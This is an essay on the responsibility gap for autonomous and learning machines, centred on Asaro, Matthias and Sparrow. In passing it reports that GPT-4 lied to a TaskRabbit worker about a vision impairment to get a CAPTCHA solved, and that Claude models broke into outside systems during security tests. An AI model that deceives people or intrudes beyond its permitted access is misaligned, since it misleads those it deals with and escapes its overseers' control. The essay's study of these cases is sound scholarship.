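# Peter Asaro's "Determinism, Machine Agency, and Responsibility" and the responsibility gap

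## What is the responsibility gap?

Peter Asaro is a philosopher of science, technology and media who teaches at The New School, a university in New York. His faculty profile there lists military robotics, autonomy, liability and punishment among his research subjects. In "Determinism, Machine Agency, and Responsibility", published in the Italian journal *Politica & Società* in 2014, he examines whether either determinism or the ability of machines to act without direct human control undermines the practice of holding someone responsible for harm, and he argues that responsibility stays with people.

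The paper belongs to a debate about the responsibility gap, a case in which a machine causes harm and no person can fairly be held responsible for it. Andreas Matthias introduced the idea in 2004. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention, would create such gaps in war.

Asaro and Sparrow are political allies. With Jürgen Altmann and Noel Sharkey, they founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) in Sheffield in September 2009. ICRAC's *Mission Statement* (2009) called for international talks to consider banning armed autonomous systems. A year later, Asaro and Sparrow both endorsed a statement from a workshop in Berlin, which warned that such systems may "obscure the moral and legal responsibility for war crimes" and demanded that at least one human be held responsible for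 every decision to use force. Matthias and Sparrow doubt that someone could fairly be held responsible for every such decision.

### Responsibility, control and knowledge

Suppose a delivery driver glances at her phone and her van runs into a parked car. She is causally responsible for the dent, which means only that she contributed to it. She is also morally responsible, meaning it is fitting to blame her, because she could have kept her eyes on the road and knew she should. Her employer did nothing wrong but will usually have to pay because of liability, the legal duty to answer for a harm through punishment or compensation.

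Changing a detail of the case can change one of these without changing the others. If the brakes had failed without warning an hour after a mechanic passed them, the driver would still have contributed to the dent, but blaming her would be unfair. If she had taken the van to visit a friend, she would be liable instead of her employer. Asaro (2016) makes this last point about a similar case in *The Liability Problem for Autonomous Artificial Agents*.

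The failed brakes excuse the driver because she could not stop the van and had no way of knowing that she couldn't. Since Aristotle, philosophers have usually held that blame requires such control and knowledge. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias says that a person is responsible only if she knows the particular facts surrounding her action, can freely form a decision to act, and can select among suitable alternatives. Holding her responsible then means expecting an explanation from her, or considering resentment, gratitude, censure or praise appropriate.

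Determinism is the thesis that earlier states and the laws of nature fix everything that happens later. It seems to threaten control, because if it is true, the driver was always going to look at her phone. Compatibilists reply that people can be morally responsible even if determinism is true. Matthias sets the dispute aside because he thinks society will face the same practical problems in ascribing responsibility whichever side is right.

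### Matthias on machines that learn

Responsibility for ordinary machines is usually easy to assign. According to Matthias, the operating manual transfers control of a machine from its maker to its user. It tells the user what the machine will do, and by running the machine on that understanding, she accepts responsibility for the results. If the machine does something outside the manual, responsibility returns to the maker. Even a candle has an unwritten manual. A man who burns his house down with a candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

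Sometimes nobody is at fault. Matthias imagines a NASA technician who steers a vehicle on Mars using radio signals that take twenty minutes to arrive, and who loses it in a hole during a sandstorm. Society blames no one and bears the cost collectively, as it does elsewhere through taxes and insurance.

So blameless accidents are nothing new, and the responsibility gap has to be something more. Matthias's claim is that learning machines create a growing class of harms for which nobody has enough control to take responsibility. Step by step, the reasoning is this:

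1. It is fair to hold a person responsible for what a machine does only if she has control over it.
2. She has control over it only if she can predict how it will behave.
3. If a machine goes on learning in use, neither its maker nor its operator can predict how it will behave.
4. So it is not fair to hold either of them responsible for what such a machine does.

Control depends on prediction because a user directs a device by knowing, from its manual, what it will do when she operates it. Matthias devotes most of his argument to the claim about learning. A traditional programmer wrote every statement herself and could inspect any of them, so the errors were hers. With an expert system, which draws conclusions from stored rules, she has less control over the order in which the program runs, but she can still read and correct the rules. A neural network instead stores what it has learned in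 the strengths of its connections, and people can find out what that is only by feeding in test cases and watching the output.

Reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error, also removes the distinction between training and use. The system keeps exploring while in use, its contents keep changing, and errors are part of how it learns. In genetic programming, simulated evolution writes the program itself. In Matthias's view, the programmer gradually loses control, partly to the machine and partly to the environment in which it learns.

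One of Matthias's examples is a ninety-floor office tower where software runs sixteen elevators and adapts to the traffic. During a week-long conference on floor 34, the software should learn to keep idle elevators there, and it should stop doing so afterwards. If a learning elevator leaves an executive stranded on that floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting at great financial cost, the manufacturer can reply that the elevator had changed its own parameters since delivery. Even if there is a proof that waiting times will approach the optimum in the long run, no one could use it to predict this particular delay. Matthias concludes that blaming the manufacturer would be unjust, since it could neither predict nor prevent the delay.

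The argument for a gap depends heavily on what exactly one has to predict to be responsible. Matthias grants that a maker can know how often its machines go wrong, but he sets this aside because a statistic cannot rule out the next error. Yet people answer for risks all the time without knowing which harm will follow. The driver with the phone could not have said which car she would hit. Matthias allows in a footnote that the elevator maker might be responsible for selling the machines without a proper warning, and calls that a different point. A critic of the gap could fairly say that this point is central, since releasing a machine with a known error rate is a decision somebody makes with knowledge and control. Asaro agrees with Matthias that designers and users cannot predict a system that learns after deployment, but he does not think this alone defeats liability, because the law could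 hold liable whoever introduced the unpredictability.

Another of Matthias's examples raises the same doubt. A program diagnoses lung cancer from biopsy images in places that have no experienced pathologist. Its designers have made missed cancers highly improbable but taken much less precaution against false alarms. Matthias excuses the programmer for the false alarms because he did the best he could. This excuse differs from the elevator maker's because the programmer foresaw the errors and had a good reason to accept them. He is cleared because his choice was justified, and he had the knowledge that is missing according to the gap argument.

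Matthias says society must either give up learning machines or face a gap that traditional concepts of responsibility cannot bridge. He thinks giving them up is unrealistic because planetary exploration, traffic control and medical diagnosis are too complicated for simple programs that people can verify. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) classes him among the "fatalists", who hold that the gap cannot be resolved, rather than the "deflationists", who expect existing institutions to absorb the remaining uncertainty. The label is a little unfair, since he ends by calling for a way to address the gap in moral practice and legislation. A more serious problem with his argument is that he mostly treats moral responsibility and liability together. The van driver's employer was liable without any control over her phone, so there can be a gap in blame without a gap in legal liability.

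### Sparrow on a weapon that commits an atrocity

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines that an aircraft directed by a sophisticated AI bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. He stipulates that there was no targeting error and no confusion in the orders. The machine had full knowledge of the situation and had reasons for the attack. Perhaps guarding prisoners would have taken too many resources, or the killing would frighten other enemy troops. If a human had done this, they would immediately be charged with a war crime. Sparrow asks who should be charged in this case, and rejects each candidate.

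The programmers are to blame if they were negligent, but they may not have been. If they told the military that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, whoever sends it into battle anyway takes on the responsibility. Sparrow puts more weight on the fact that a machine that learns from experience can make choices its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Blaming them for those choices would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

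Armed forces prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible, which seems more promising. An officer who orders long-range artillery fire knows that shells may land off target, and he answers for the deaths if they do. Sparrow accepts this comparison for weapons that are merely unpredictable, but not for weapons that really choose their own targets, because the officer's orders influence what those weapons do without determining it. The more autonomous the weapon, the greater the danger of punishing an officer for a decision he did not control.

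Sparrow's argument is weak here. He says that free will is too large a topic for his paper, and that the sense in which the machine "could" attack the wrong target "must remain somewhat mysterious". Yet this sense of "could" is supposed to separate the robot from the artillery shell. He also concedes in a note that other people can share responsibility for what an autonomous agent does, for instance because they are responsible for the circumstances in which it acts. A commander who launches the weapon seems to fit that description.

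Requiring a human to approve each attack would avoid the problem for a time. Sparrow doubts the requirement would last, because combat is becoming too fast for human decisions, enemies can disrupt the communications link, and forces that wait for approval will be at a disadvantage against those that do not. Even a pilot who makes the final decision may depend on a computer to tell friend from foe.

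The remaining candidate is the machine itself. Sparrow accepts that a robot could be causally responsible for deaths, but finds moral responsibility harder to assign. To hold someone morally responsible is to treat them as a proper object of blame and therefore of punishment, and it is unclear how anyone would punish a machine. One could dock any wages it earned, confine it, send shocks through its damage sensors, or destroy it. Sparrow thinks none of this is punishment unless the machine suffers, and its suffering must move people as human suffering does. If it later turned out to be innocent, they would have to feel that they had seriously wronged it and owed it compensation. Sparrow believes that no machine will ever meet this standard. One that did would be a moral person, and sending it to war would no longer spare lives that matter.

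Sparrow compares autonomous weapons with child soldiers. Children make their own decisions, so those who order them into battle do not fully control them, but the children do not understand the morality of their actions well enough to deserve punishment. Sparrow expects autonomous weapons to be in a similar position for the foreseeable future, too independent for a commander to be responsible for what they do, but not yet moral agents, meaning beings that can be morally responsible for their own actions.

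This argument, if correct, shows only that nobody is responsible. To show that using the weapon is wrong, Sparrow needs a further premise, which he takes from just war theory's principles for conduct during the fighting (*jus in bello*). He argues that these require someone who can justly answer for the deaths. Killing enemies without anyone accepting responsibility treats them "like vermin", and their relatives are entitled to know who is responsible and what the reasons were. There is also a practical reason for the requirement, since nobody can prosecute a war crime without a person to charge. Sparrow accepts that blameless accidents happen in every war, but he objects to weapons whose nature makes it typically impossible to hold anyone responsible. An army could simply declare the commander responsible, but that would be unfair to the commander instead of to the victims, so he concludes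 that using such weapons is unethical.

### Where the two arguments differ

Matthias's argument covers learning machines in general, including elevators and robot pets, and he thinks people will keep using them. Sparrow's conclusion is stricter but covers only autonomous weapons. It depends on a premise about what fighters owe their enemies, and someone who rejected that premise could agree that no one can be held responsible for what the weapon does and still deploy it. The premise also doesn't carry over easily to civilian life, where few would say that an elevator may run only if some person is to blame for each delay.

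Matthias and Sparrow also disagree about why people are not responsible for the harm. Matthias thinks it is because they cannot predict what the machine will do. Sparrow thinks a commander who uses an unpredictable weapon is still responsible, just as the artillery officer is, so his argument requires a machine that makes its own choices in some stronger sense. This is a larger claim about machine agency, the capacity to select and carry out actions without direct human control, and Sparrow did not make it about the weapons already in service when he wrote.

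The premise of unpredictability partly fits present AI agents. In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* that its models had broken into real outside systems in four incidents during security tests, and that its pre-release audits had not warned of misconduct so severe. But the company had already described milder forms of the same recklessness, and the models could reach the internet only because the test environment was misconfigured.

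## Do determinism and machine agency take responsibility away from people?

I could not access the text of Asaro's 2014 paper, so what follows analyses the question the paper addresses. The views credited to him come from his other papers and public remarks.

Someone might excuse people for what a machine does by arguing that the machine could not have done anything else, or by arguing that the machine, not its makers or users, chose what to do. A defendant would struggle to use both excuses, since the machine is a mere mechanism in the first and something like a person in the second.

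### The argument from determinism

Some processes are deterministic whether or not the universe as a whole is. Lecture notes from Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi give the example of a Turing machine, an idealised computer that moves from each step to the next by a fixed rule. An excuse built on this would run:

1. A machine's program, its internal state and its input together fix what it does.
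2. What is fixed in this way could not have been otherwise.
3. Responsibility requires that one could have done otherwise.
4. So the machine is not responsible for what it does, and neither is anyone else.

The last clause does not follow. Suppose an automatic gate closes on a cyclist because a technician set its sensor to ignore small objects. The gate had to close, given that setting, the program and the cyclist's approach. But the technician could have chosen another setting, and that is consistent with steps 1 to 3.

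The argument applies to her only if determinism is true of people as well. In that case it excuses everyone for everything, including the van driver who looked at her phone, whether or not a machine was involved. Some philosophers accept that nobody ever deserves blame, but they can still hold the gate's owner liable for the cyclist's injuries.

Some compatibilists reject step 2 for people. They say the technician could have chosen another setting in the sense that matters, because she would have done so if she had wanted to, and determinism doesn't rule that out. Others reject step 3, many of them using a kind of example that Harry Frankfurt introduced in 1969. In a common later version, a man votes for a candidate for his own reasons. Unknown to him, a surgeon has put a device in his brain that would have forced him to vote that way if he had wavered. He never wavers, so the device does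 nothing. He could not have voted differently, yet he seems as responsible for his vote as anyone else. Critics answer that the device needs some sign of how he is about to decide, and that a fully reliable sign would mean his decision was already determined. Whether he can be responsible for a determined decision is the point in dispute.

If the example works, responsibility depends on how a decision actually came about. The technician was in a hurry and wanted to go home. If a colleague had mentioned cyclists, she would have changed the setting. On this view, her ability to respond to reasons can make her blameworthy even if her choice was physically determined long ago.

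If the gate's software used a true random number generator, step 1 would be false, but the technician would have no more control than before. The Texas A&M notes describe an old dilemma along these lines, in which free will seems impossible whether or not determinism is true.

### The argument from machine agency

The other excuse is that the machine rather than a person selected the harmful act, so the chain from the harm back to the machine's makers and users is broken.

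*Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (2026) examines a current version of this problem, in which an activist configures and launches a system of AI agents to carry out a cyberattack, then takes no further part. He gave the system a goal that included harm, but the system decides what harm to cause and how. The paper considers whether his act meets the test of direct causation, which on one formulation requires the harm to follow in a single causal step, though here it follows in many. The test helps to determine whether a civilian is taking a direct part in hostilities, and so whether enemy forces may attack him, but not whether he is to blame. Lawyers had trouble applying it even before AI was involved. The experts behind the Tallinn Manual, a guide to the international law of cyber operations, could not agree whether supplying malware while knowing of its hostile use was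 direct enough.

Courts have long held that an intervening act (in Latin, *novus actus interveniens*) can break the chain of causation between a person's conduct and a later harm. In 2007, the House of Lords ruled in *R v Kennedy (No 2)* that someone who supplies an illegal drug is never guilty of manslaughter if the buyer, a "fully-informed and responsible adult", freely takes it and dies. The judges reasoned that informed adults of sound mind make their own decisions, so the supplier does not cause what they choose to do.

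The same reasoning explains the exceptions. The chain of causation normally stays unbroken if the later actor is a young child, or acts under duress or by mistake. A poisoner who gives a nurse a syringe of poison labelled as medicine is guilty of murder if the patient dies, even though the nurse decided to inject it. Lawyers call the nurse an innocent agent.

A machine that cannot answer for its acts is closer to the nurse than to the drug buyer. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce has prepared a legal statement on AI harms which starts from the premise that an AI system has no legal personality in English law and so cannot itself be legally responsible. A speaker discussing the statement, quoted in the Law Gazette, said that in most real examples the cause of the harm is someone's use of AI, or sometimes a decision not to use it.

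The argument from machine agency faces a dilemma. If the machine is not a responsible agent, its choice does not break the chain of responsibility as a free adult's choice does. If it is a responsible agent, the chain may break, but then the machine is responsible and there is no gap of the kind Matthias and Sparrow describe. Sparrow needs a machine independent enough to relieve the commander of responsibility but unable to bear that responsibility itself. His own comparison with child soldiers counts against this, because a child's immaturity is usually a reason to hold responsible the adult who gave the orders. Sparrow could reply that the adult is to blame for sending children to war but not for each killing they commit. That is a fair reply, though the adult would still be responsible for a great deal.

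Even if a machine were fully responsible for its actions, other people could still be responsible too. *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, summarises a proposal to apply two existing doctrines, innocent agency and command responsibility, to robots that are autonomous in a strong sense. Under command responsibility, a superior can be guilty for failing to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates who are themselves guilty. In ordinary criminal law, too, someone who helps a free adult commit a crime can be convicted without having caused it.

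A defendant has a better version of the excuse, but it has little to do with agency. In negligence cases, an independent event can break the chain of causation even when no free actor is involved, as CLIC's *Legal causation*, a Hong Kong legal guide, explains. A freak storm might be such an event. The Law Commission of England and Wales considered how this could apply to AI in a 2025 discussion paper. Defendants might argue that outputs nobody predicted are intervening causes, according to PPC Land's *Law Commission publishes discussion paper on AI legal challenges*.

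*Operational Agency* (2026) argues that when a developer builds a system with a high-risk profile, the system's later actions are not an intervening cause, because they are the risk that the developer created and failed to reduce. This is convincing when the harm is of the kind that made the system risky, but less so when the harm is truly novel. Either way, the dispute becomes one about what the developer could foresee. *Operational Agency* allows that a malicious user can break the chain of causation, though a developer who made the tool easy to exploit may still share the liability.

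*Acting with AI* (2026) adapts the rule about the van driver who visits a friend, a detour that lawyers call a frolic, to a related case. A conversational agent drifts into producing self-harm content that the user neither requested nor encouraged. The paper calls this a "computational frolic" and holds that it ends the user's liability completely. The van driver becomes liable for the detour, but here the developer is liable instead of the agent, for a design with no mechanism to check the agent's course against the user's goals.

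People also seem to hold humans more responsible than machines. In an experiment reported in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants assigned more causality and blame to a human than to an AI even when both made the same decision. They also gave the developer a strong causal role, which reduced the causality they assigned to the user. These intuitions matter in court because legal causation often rests on common sense, but the experiment doesn't show that they are fair.

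The legal scholar Daria Kim thinks the word "autonomous" misdirects the discussion. In *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Become a “Black Hole” for Human Agency* (2023), she argues that the main difficulty for tort law is how widely causation is spread between human conduct and harm. If she is right, courts will more often find too many people who could be held responsible than none.

### Whose purposes does a machine serve?

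Asaro accepts part of the argument from machine agency. His 2016 paper on liability describes artificial agents as having causal agency without legal agency, which means that they can act in the world but cannot be held legally responsible for what they do. The misuse of an ordinary product usually involves a person who can be held liable. If someone uses a hammer as a weapon, he is liable and the manufacturer is not. With a learning system, the surprising behaviour may come from the data, which cannot be liable. Asaro therefore thinks machine agency makes it harder to assign liability to people, but he doesn't treat it as a reason to stop trying. As a next step, he proposes to separate the purposes of machines from those of the people who use them, and to distinguish kinds of agency accordingly.

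The idea that machines have purposes goes back to cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In 1943 Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow defined purposeful behaviour as behaviour directed at a goal. Their examples included a target-seeking torpedo, which repeatedly measures how far it is off course and steers to reduce the error. On this definition, something can have a purpose without wanting anything. The philosopher Richard Taylor objected in 1950 that the definition would make far too many things purposeful.

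The historian of cybernetics Roberto Cordeschi traced autonomous weapons back to that field and concluded that a ban on them was not feasible. In *Roberto Cordeschi on Cybernetics and Autonomous Weapons* (2016), Asaro defends the practical value of a ban, using ideas from second-order cybernetics, which treats the observer as part of the system under study. He also criticises some of the assumptions that Wiener and other early cyberneticians made about purpose and knowledge.

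The torpedo illustrates why the distinction matters. Suppose it homes in on engine noise and sinks a hospital ship. By the 1943 definition it has achieved its purpose, because it reached the source of the noise. The crew failed to achieve theirs, which was to sink a warship. They also had reasons for firing, which someone can ask them to justify. So even if the torpedo had a goal, it doesn't follow that its goal replaced theirs. The distinction would be harder to apply to a machine that set its own goals, which Asaro allows that future systems might do.

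After the Second World War, Wiener argued against using learning machines for military purposes, based on what people could and could not know about them. Cordeschi and Guglielmo Tamburrini recount his argument in *Intelligent machines and warfare*.

Asaro gives advice on how to keep responsibility with people, which implies that it can be weakened. In *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, Asaro (2012) argues that individuals and states have a duty not to delegate to a machine the authority to initiate lethal force. In remarks quoted in Stanford CIS's *Killer Machines and Sex Robots*, he calls targeting a weapon "a moral act" and pulling the trigger another, and says neither should become fully autonomous. In Kumar's (2016) profile, *AI Researcher Peter Asaro*, he says that as systems become less predictable, commanders feel less responsible for them, and so a system must let people "actually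 exercise their moral agency".

### The start button

*The Start Button Problem* (Calderonio, 2025), a more recent defence of human responsibility, begins with a safety test of GPT-4, OpenAI's language model. Testers prompted the model to hire a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that keeps automated programs out of websites. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have a vision impairment. Nobody had explicitly told it to lie, so Calderonio asks whether the lie was the machine's own action.

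Calderonio answers with a thought experiment about a car factory that needs a person only to press a button at the start of each production cycle. One day a part is missing, and the robots change the car's design to do without it. He denies that the robots decided anything, because they executed a program that allowed for adaptation and, unlike a person who can stay in bed after the alarm clock rings, could not refuse to start. Programming the factory to disobey at random would not change this, because the refusal would express the programmer's will.

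For the same reason, Calderonio describes pressing the button as activation rather than delegation. Delegating a task normally requires the other party to accept it, and responsibility then moves to that party, but a program cannot accept or decline. Calderonio applies this to a commander who launches an autonomous weapon that kills the wrong person. The commander is open to blame because he chose to launch it and could foresee that a system operating on its own might make mistakes.

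This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the commander did nothing, but it is weaker as an account of agency. Nobody brings herself into existence, and people still become agents. Calderonio says that children outgrow their dependence, while an AI always needs activation and input from people. But *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) points out that an agent's owner may die while the agent continues to operate. Its inputs could then come from its surroundings or from other programs, long after anyone activated it. Calderonio's treatment of refusal also revives the argument from determinism. If a refusal doesn't count because it is only the execution of code, a determinist could say something similar about a person's brain.

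Pressing the button is also a weak basis for blame on its own. Calderonio says that nothing would have happened without it, but a hunting accident also wouldn't have happened if the hunter's grandmother had never been born. The commander differs from the grandmother because he acted deliberately and had some idea of what might follow. Calderonio relies on this difference when he says that errors are foreseeable. Yet he grants that it may be too much to hold the factory operator entirely responsible for a change she could neither foresee nor control. At one point he claims only to narrow the responsibility gap, which is better supported than his later claim to have an argument that could close it.

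### Deterministic but unpredictable

These points do not refute Matthias's argument, because it depends on what people can know. He does not claim that learning machines are free or that determinism excuses anyone. *The Accountability Horizon* describes him as holding that such machines are impossible to predict in principle. A deterministic machine may be a counterexample, since anyone who knew its program, state and inputs exactly could work out what it would do, but in practice people rarely know all three well enough.

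For example, a rule might replace a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1 − x), then do the same to each result. The rule is deterministic, so 0.3 always becomes 0.84 and then 0.5376. But someone who measures the starting value with an error of one millionth might make a forecast from 0.300001.

| Steps | Actual value | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300000 | 0.300001 |
| 10 | 0.0434 | 0.0430 |
| 15 | 0.1770 | 0.1505 |
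| 20 | 0.9418 | 0.0331 |

On average, the error roughly doubles at each step. Twenty doublings multiply it by about a million, which makes it about as large as the whole range of possible values and the forecast useless. Better measurement extends the forecast only slowly, since predicting another twenty steps would require knowing the starting value to about one part in a trillion.

Learning machines can be hard to predict even without this sensitivity. The behavior of Matthias's elevators depends on future passengers, so even an exact copy of the software would not show what the elevators will do next week. Engineers who had recorded every input could replay a fault afterwards, but that would be too late to prevent it. Asaro thinks it may be impossible even in principle to predict what certain machines will do, and that in practice people will often be unable to. Unpredictability in practice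 can be enough to excuse someone from blame. The van driver was not to blame when the brakes failed, even though the failure followed the laws of physics.

Still, from almost any starting value, about a fifth of the sequence's results will be above 0.9 in the long run. Imagine that each result above 0.9 injured someone. Nobody with an imperfect measurement of the starting value could say far in advance which steps would cause injuries, but a person who understood the rule would know that injuries were coming. It could be fair to blame her for starting the sequence, even though it would be unfair to blame her for failing to foresee the injury at step 20.

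## Could a machine be responsible for what it does?

Asaro would have to limit his claim that responsibility stays with people if machines could bear it too. In his 2016 paper, he says that present machines are not legal persons, but he allows that later ones might become both legal and moral agents. Society would then have to decide whether to give them some or all of the rights that people or corporations have.

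Asaro expects two difficulties with holding a machine responsible. The first is deciding what counts as the machine. Suppose a thousand delivery robots run the same program and one of them knocks down a pedestrian. The defendant could be that copy or, as Asaro thinks copyright law might suggest, all thousand copies together. If the robots kept learning once in use, the other 999 may not have the same fault. The second difficulty is punishment. Deleting the program achieves little if there is a backup, and Sparrow doubts that anything done to a machine that cannot suffer counts as punishment. Retraining might prevent another accident, but it need not be punishment, since engineers also repair products that nobody blames.

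Even so, Asaro calls this "likely to be the easier problem". He doesn't explain why, but he notes that existing liability law might then apply to machines that qualify as legal persons. For now a machine cannot be a proper defendant, and Asaro thinks it is harder to write rules that compensate victims fairly and still encourage useful inventions.

A court could declare a robot to be a person, as the law does with corporations, but Asaro thinks this does not really solve the problem, and refers to his 2011 chapter, *A Body to Kick, But Still No Soul to Damn*. The declaration gives the robot no money and no understanding of what it did, so it matters what a machine would need to qualify.

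### List on free will in machines

Many philosophers think that only a being with free will can be morally responsible. In *Can AI systems have free will?* (2024), the philosopher Christian List argues that some machines could have it. He follows Daniel Dennett, who understood free will as an ordinary ability to choose and control one's actions, which does not require breaking the laws of nature. List's definition requires intentional agency, alternative possibilities and causal control.

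Intentional agency is the capacity to pursue goals on the basis of beliefs and desires. List tests whether a machine has it by asking whether beliefs and desires explain the machine's behaviour better than its code does. Language models are a disputed case because they can give inconsistent answers when users reword a question. But List cites an experiment by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, who found individual units inside language models that encode where places are and when events happened. These look like ingredients of beliefs about the world.

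An agent has alternative possibilities if more than one course of action is sometimes open to it. Determinism seems to rule this out for machines. List answers that what is possible depends on the level at which the system is described. For example, a delivery robot at a fork in the road might have registered that both routes are clear. Many arrangements of its memory fit that description, and one might always lead it left while another always leads it right. Someone who knew the exact arrangement would find only one possible next step. But at the level of beliefs and goals, the two arrangements are the same state, and from that state the robot could turn either way. List thinks this level is the relevant one for choice.

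Philosophers who think determinism rules out free will can object that the robot doesn't control whether its memory is in arrangement A or B. That is true, but people don't control the exact state of their neurons either. The strongest form of List's argument is that if determinism in the brain leaves people free, determinism in a machine's circuits is no reason to deny that the machine is free.

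Causal control requires that the agent's beliefs and intentions make the difference to what it does. In List's example, he raises his arm to vote "yes" in a committee. He would not have raised it without the intention to vote yes, and with that intention he would also have raised it in similar circumstances. One could test the robot by checking whether it turns left when, and only when, it registers that the right-hand road is blocked, even as the details of its memory vary.

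List attributes free will to a system only where treating it as an agent explains its behaviour better than a mechanical rule does. This excludes simple chess computers and thermostats, even though one can say that a thermostat turns on the heating because it "believes" the room is too cold, since a mechanical rule explains their behaviour equally well. The test is sensible but awkward, because a neural network might lose its claim to free will once engineers learned to explain it mechanically. List can partly avoid this problem by treating a good explanation as evidence of agency and not as what agency consists in. He points out that a driving licence is likewise evidence that someone can drive, not the ability itself.

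List is also less troubled than Calderonio by machines that do nothing until someone activates them. He compares them to hibernating animals, whose agency is dormant for part of the time.

Meeting all three conditions would not make a machine morally responsible. List says that responsibility also requires a capacity for moral thinking, which animals arguably lack even though they make choices. A machine with free will in his sense but without this capacity would be like a dog that bites a child. The dog may have chosen to bite, but people hold its owner responsible. List's argument does not undermine Asaro's claim about machines like this, but it removes one reason to think the claim will be true of every future machine.

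Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024), in *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*, argue that some current or near-future machines can deserve a limited kind of blame. They imagine Travis, a taxi driver who cares only about profit. In a dark lane he finds a man lying in the road and drives over him, because stopping would take time and nobody is watching. A self-driving taxi called Tesber, with the same goal and information, does the same. They argue that if Travis is blameworthy because he is indifferent to moral considerations, then so is Tesber.

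They use "blame" to mean a negative moral judgement of the agent together with disapproval of its conduct. Blaming Tesber in this sense does not imply that it deserves punishment or owes anyone an explanation. Asaro could accept this, because disapproving of the taxi does not settle who should compensate the man's family or how much blame belongs to whoever gave Tesber the goal of maximising profit.

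### Does being designed rule out responsibility?

In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, Hakli and Mäkelä think the origin of a machine's goals is decisive. Critics of robot responsibility usually name a capacity robots lack, such as consciousness, and engineers reply that they will build it into the next model. Hakli and Mäkelä avoid this exchange by granting the robot every capacity of a moral agent, including emotions and critical reflection on its own values. They still doubt it would be responsible, because responsibility also requires autonomy, or self-government, and they think autonomy depends on how the robot acquired those capacities.

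They rely on an example from the philosopher Alfred Mele. Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and loves it. Her colleague Beth is equally talented but has decided, after years of reflection, that many things matter more than philosophy. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann, so he hires brainwashers who secretly replace Beth's values with Ann's. Beth now works as hard as Ann, enjoys it, and approves of her new life whenever she reflects on it. Mele says Ann is autonomous and Beth is not, although they are now psychologically alike in every relevant way. Beth's new values are compelled, because she cannot get rid of them and did not arrange to have them.

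Unlike Beth, a new robot has no earlier values to lose. Mele extends his account to such cases by imagining a devil who creates an agent with fixed values. Hakli and Mäkelä think robots are like this agent. Even a robot that learns needs an initial objective, such as a reward to maximise, or it would have no motive to learn. Its designers choose that objective, the robot cannot drop it, and it guides the robot's later learning. Hakli and Mäkelä contrast such robots with a man who takes his values from a tyrannical soldier father and becomes a mercenary, but then grows uneasy about the killing and eventually becomes a peace activist.

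But people do not choose their upbringing or their genes either. Hakli and Mäkelä reply that they object only to influence that works like manipulation, not to outside influence in general. This reply would be stronger if manipulation needed a manipulator, but they follow Mele in saying that compulsion can occur without any agent behind it. Evolution gave people hunger, fear of pain and attachment to their children. People did not choose these drives and few could shed them, so much human conduct seems compelled too. Hakli and Mäkelä could say that people can reflect on their drives and resist them, but they have already granted that the robot can reflect critically.

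The argument also assumes that responsibility requires authentic values. *Moral zombies* agrees that algorithms are not moral agents but holds that even inauthentic agents can be responsible. Hakli and Mäkelä say they aim to diagnose a common intuition about robots, not to prove it correct.

Philosophers of free will have long argued over similar cases involving people. *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1* describes a case in which neuroscientists press a button that makes Professor Plum reason selfishly, knowing he will then decide to kill someone. Plum seems not to be responsible. The interference comes much earlier in Mele's case, where a goddess called Diana creates a zygote in a deterministic universe, knowing it will grow into a man, Ernie, who will perform a certain action thirty years later. Ernie is closer to a designed robot than Beth is, because Diana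 did all her work before he was born.

Some compatibilists say that Ernie is responsible because he does not differ in any relevant way from an ordinary person in a deterministic universe. If they are right, having a designer does not excuse a robot either. Others say he is not responsible and look for something unusual in his history. In 2017, Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias proposed looking for the source of an action, the earlier factor with the most stable causal connection to it. The source of Ernie's action is Diana's choice, whereas parents rarely have such stable influence over what their children do as adults. By this test, a robot built to perform a particular action would not be responsible for it, but a robot whose values came from something like evolution might be.

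Those who think determinism rules out responsibility hold that nobody in Ernie's universe is responsible, including Ernie, so a robot's having a designer is not what keeps it from being responsible. Each of these replies leaves room for a responsible designed agent, though some put tighter limits than others on how engineers could build one.

If history matters in the way Deery and Nahmias suggest, a machine is most plausibly responsible when its designers had little influence on what it came to value. Matthias would say those designers are also the hardest to blame fairly. This is a problem for Asaro because responsibility could move to the machine in the same cases where his claim about people is weakest.

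Even if Hakli and Mäkelä were right that no machine could ever be responsible, this would not help Asaro much, because it would not follow that some person is. The dean intended Beth to change as she did, but engineers rarely intend the harm that a learning robot causes. *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019), a later article by Hakli and Mäkelä, denies that robots can bear even partial responsibility, but also says that people lose both control and knowledge when they hand decisions to such machines. Sparrow could accept all of this, so Asaro needs a separate reason to hold people responsible, such as their decision to take the risk.

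### Responsibility as a social practice

Another approach begins with how people hold one another responsible. P. F. Strawson argued in 1962 that this practice rests on attitudes such as resentment and gratitude, and that people can take part in it without first settling whether determinism is true. *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community* applies his method to robots, arguing that in practice people judge one another by behaviour and that some robots could in principle pass the same test. The article sets a higher standard for full moral autonomy, which it argues is neither a realistic nor a desirable goal for robot design.

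*Delegating Responsibilities to Intelligent Autonomous Systems* (2025) treats responsibility as a role within a system, distributed among people and machines. *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* takes a view closer to Asaro's, that responsibility belongs to the people who design machines and delegate tasks to them. However, this conclusion depends largely on defining moral agency to include accountability.

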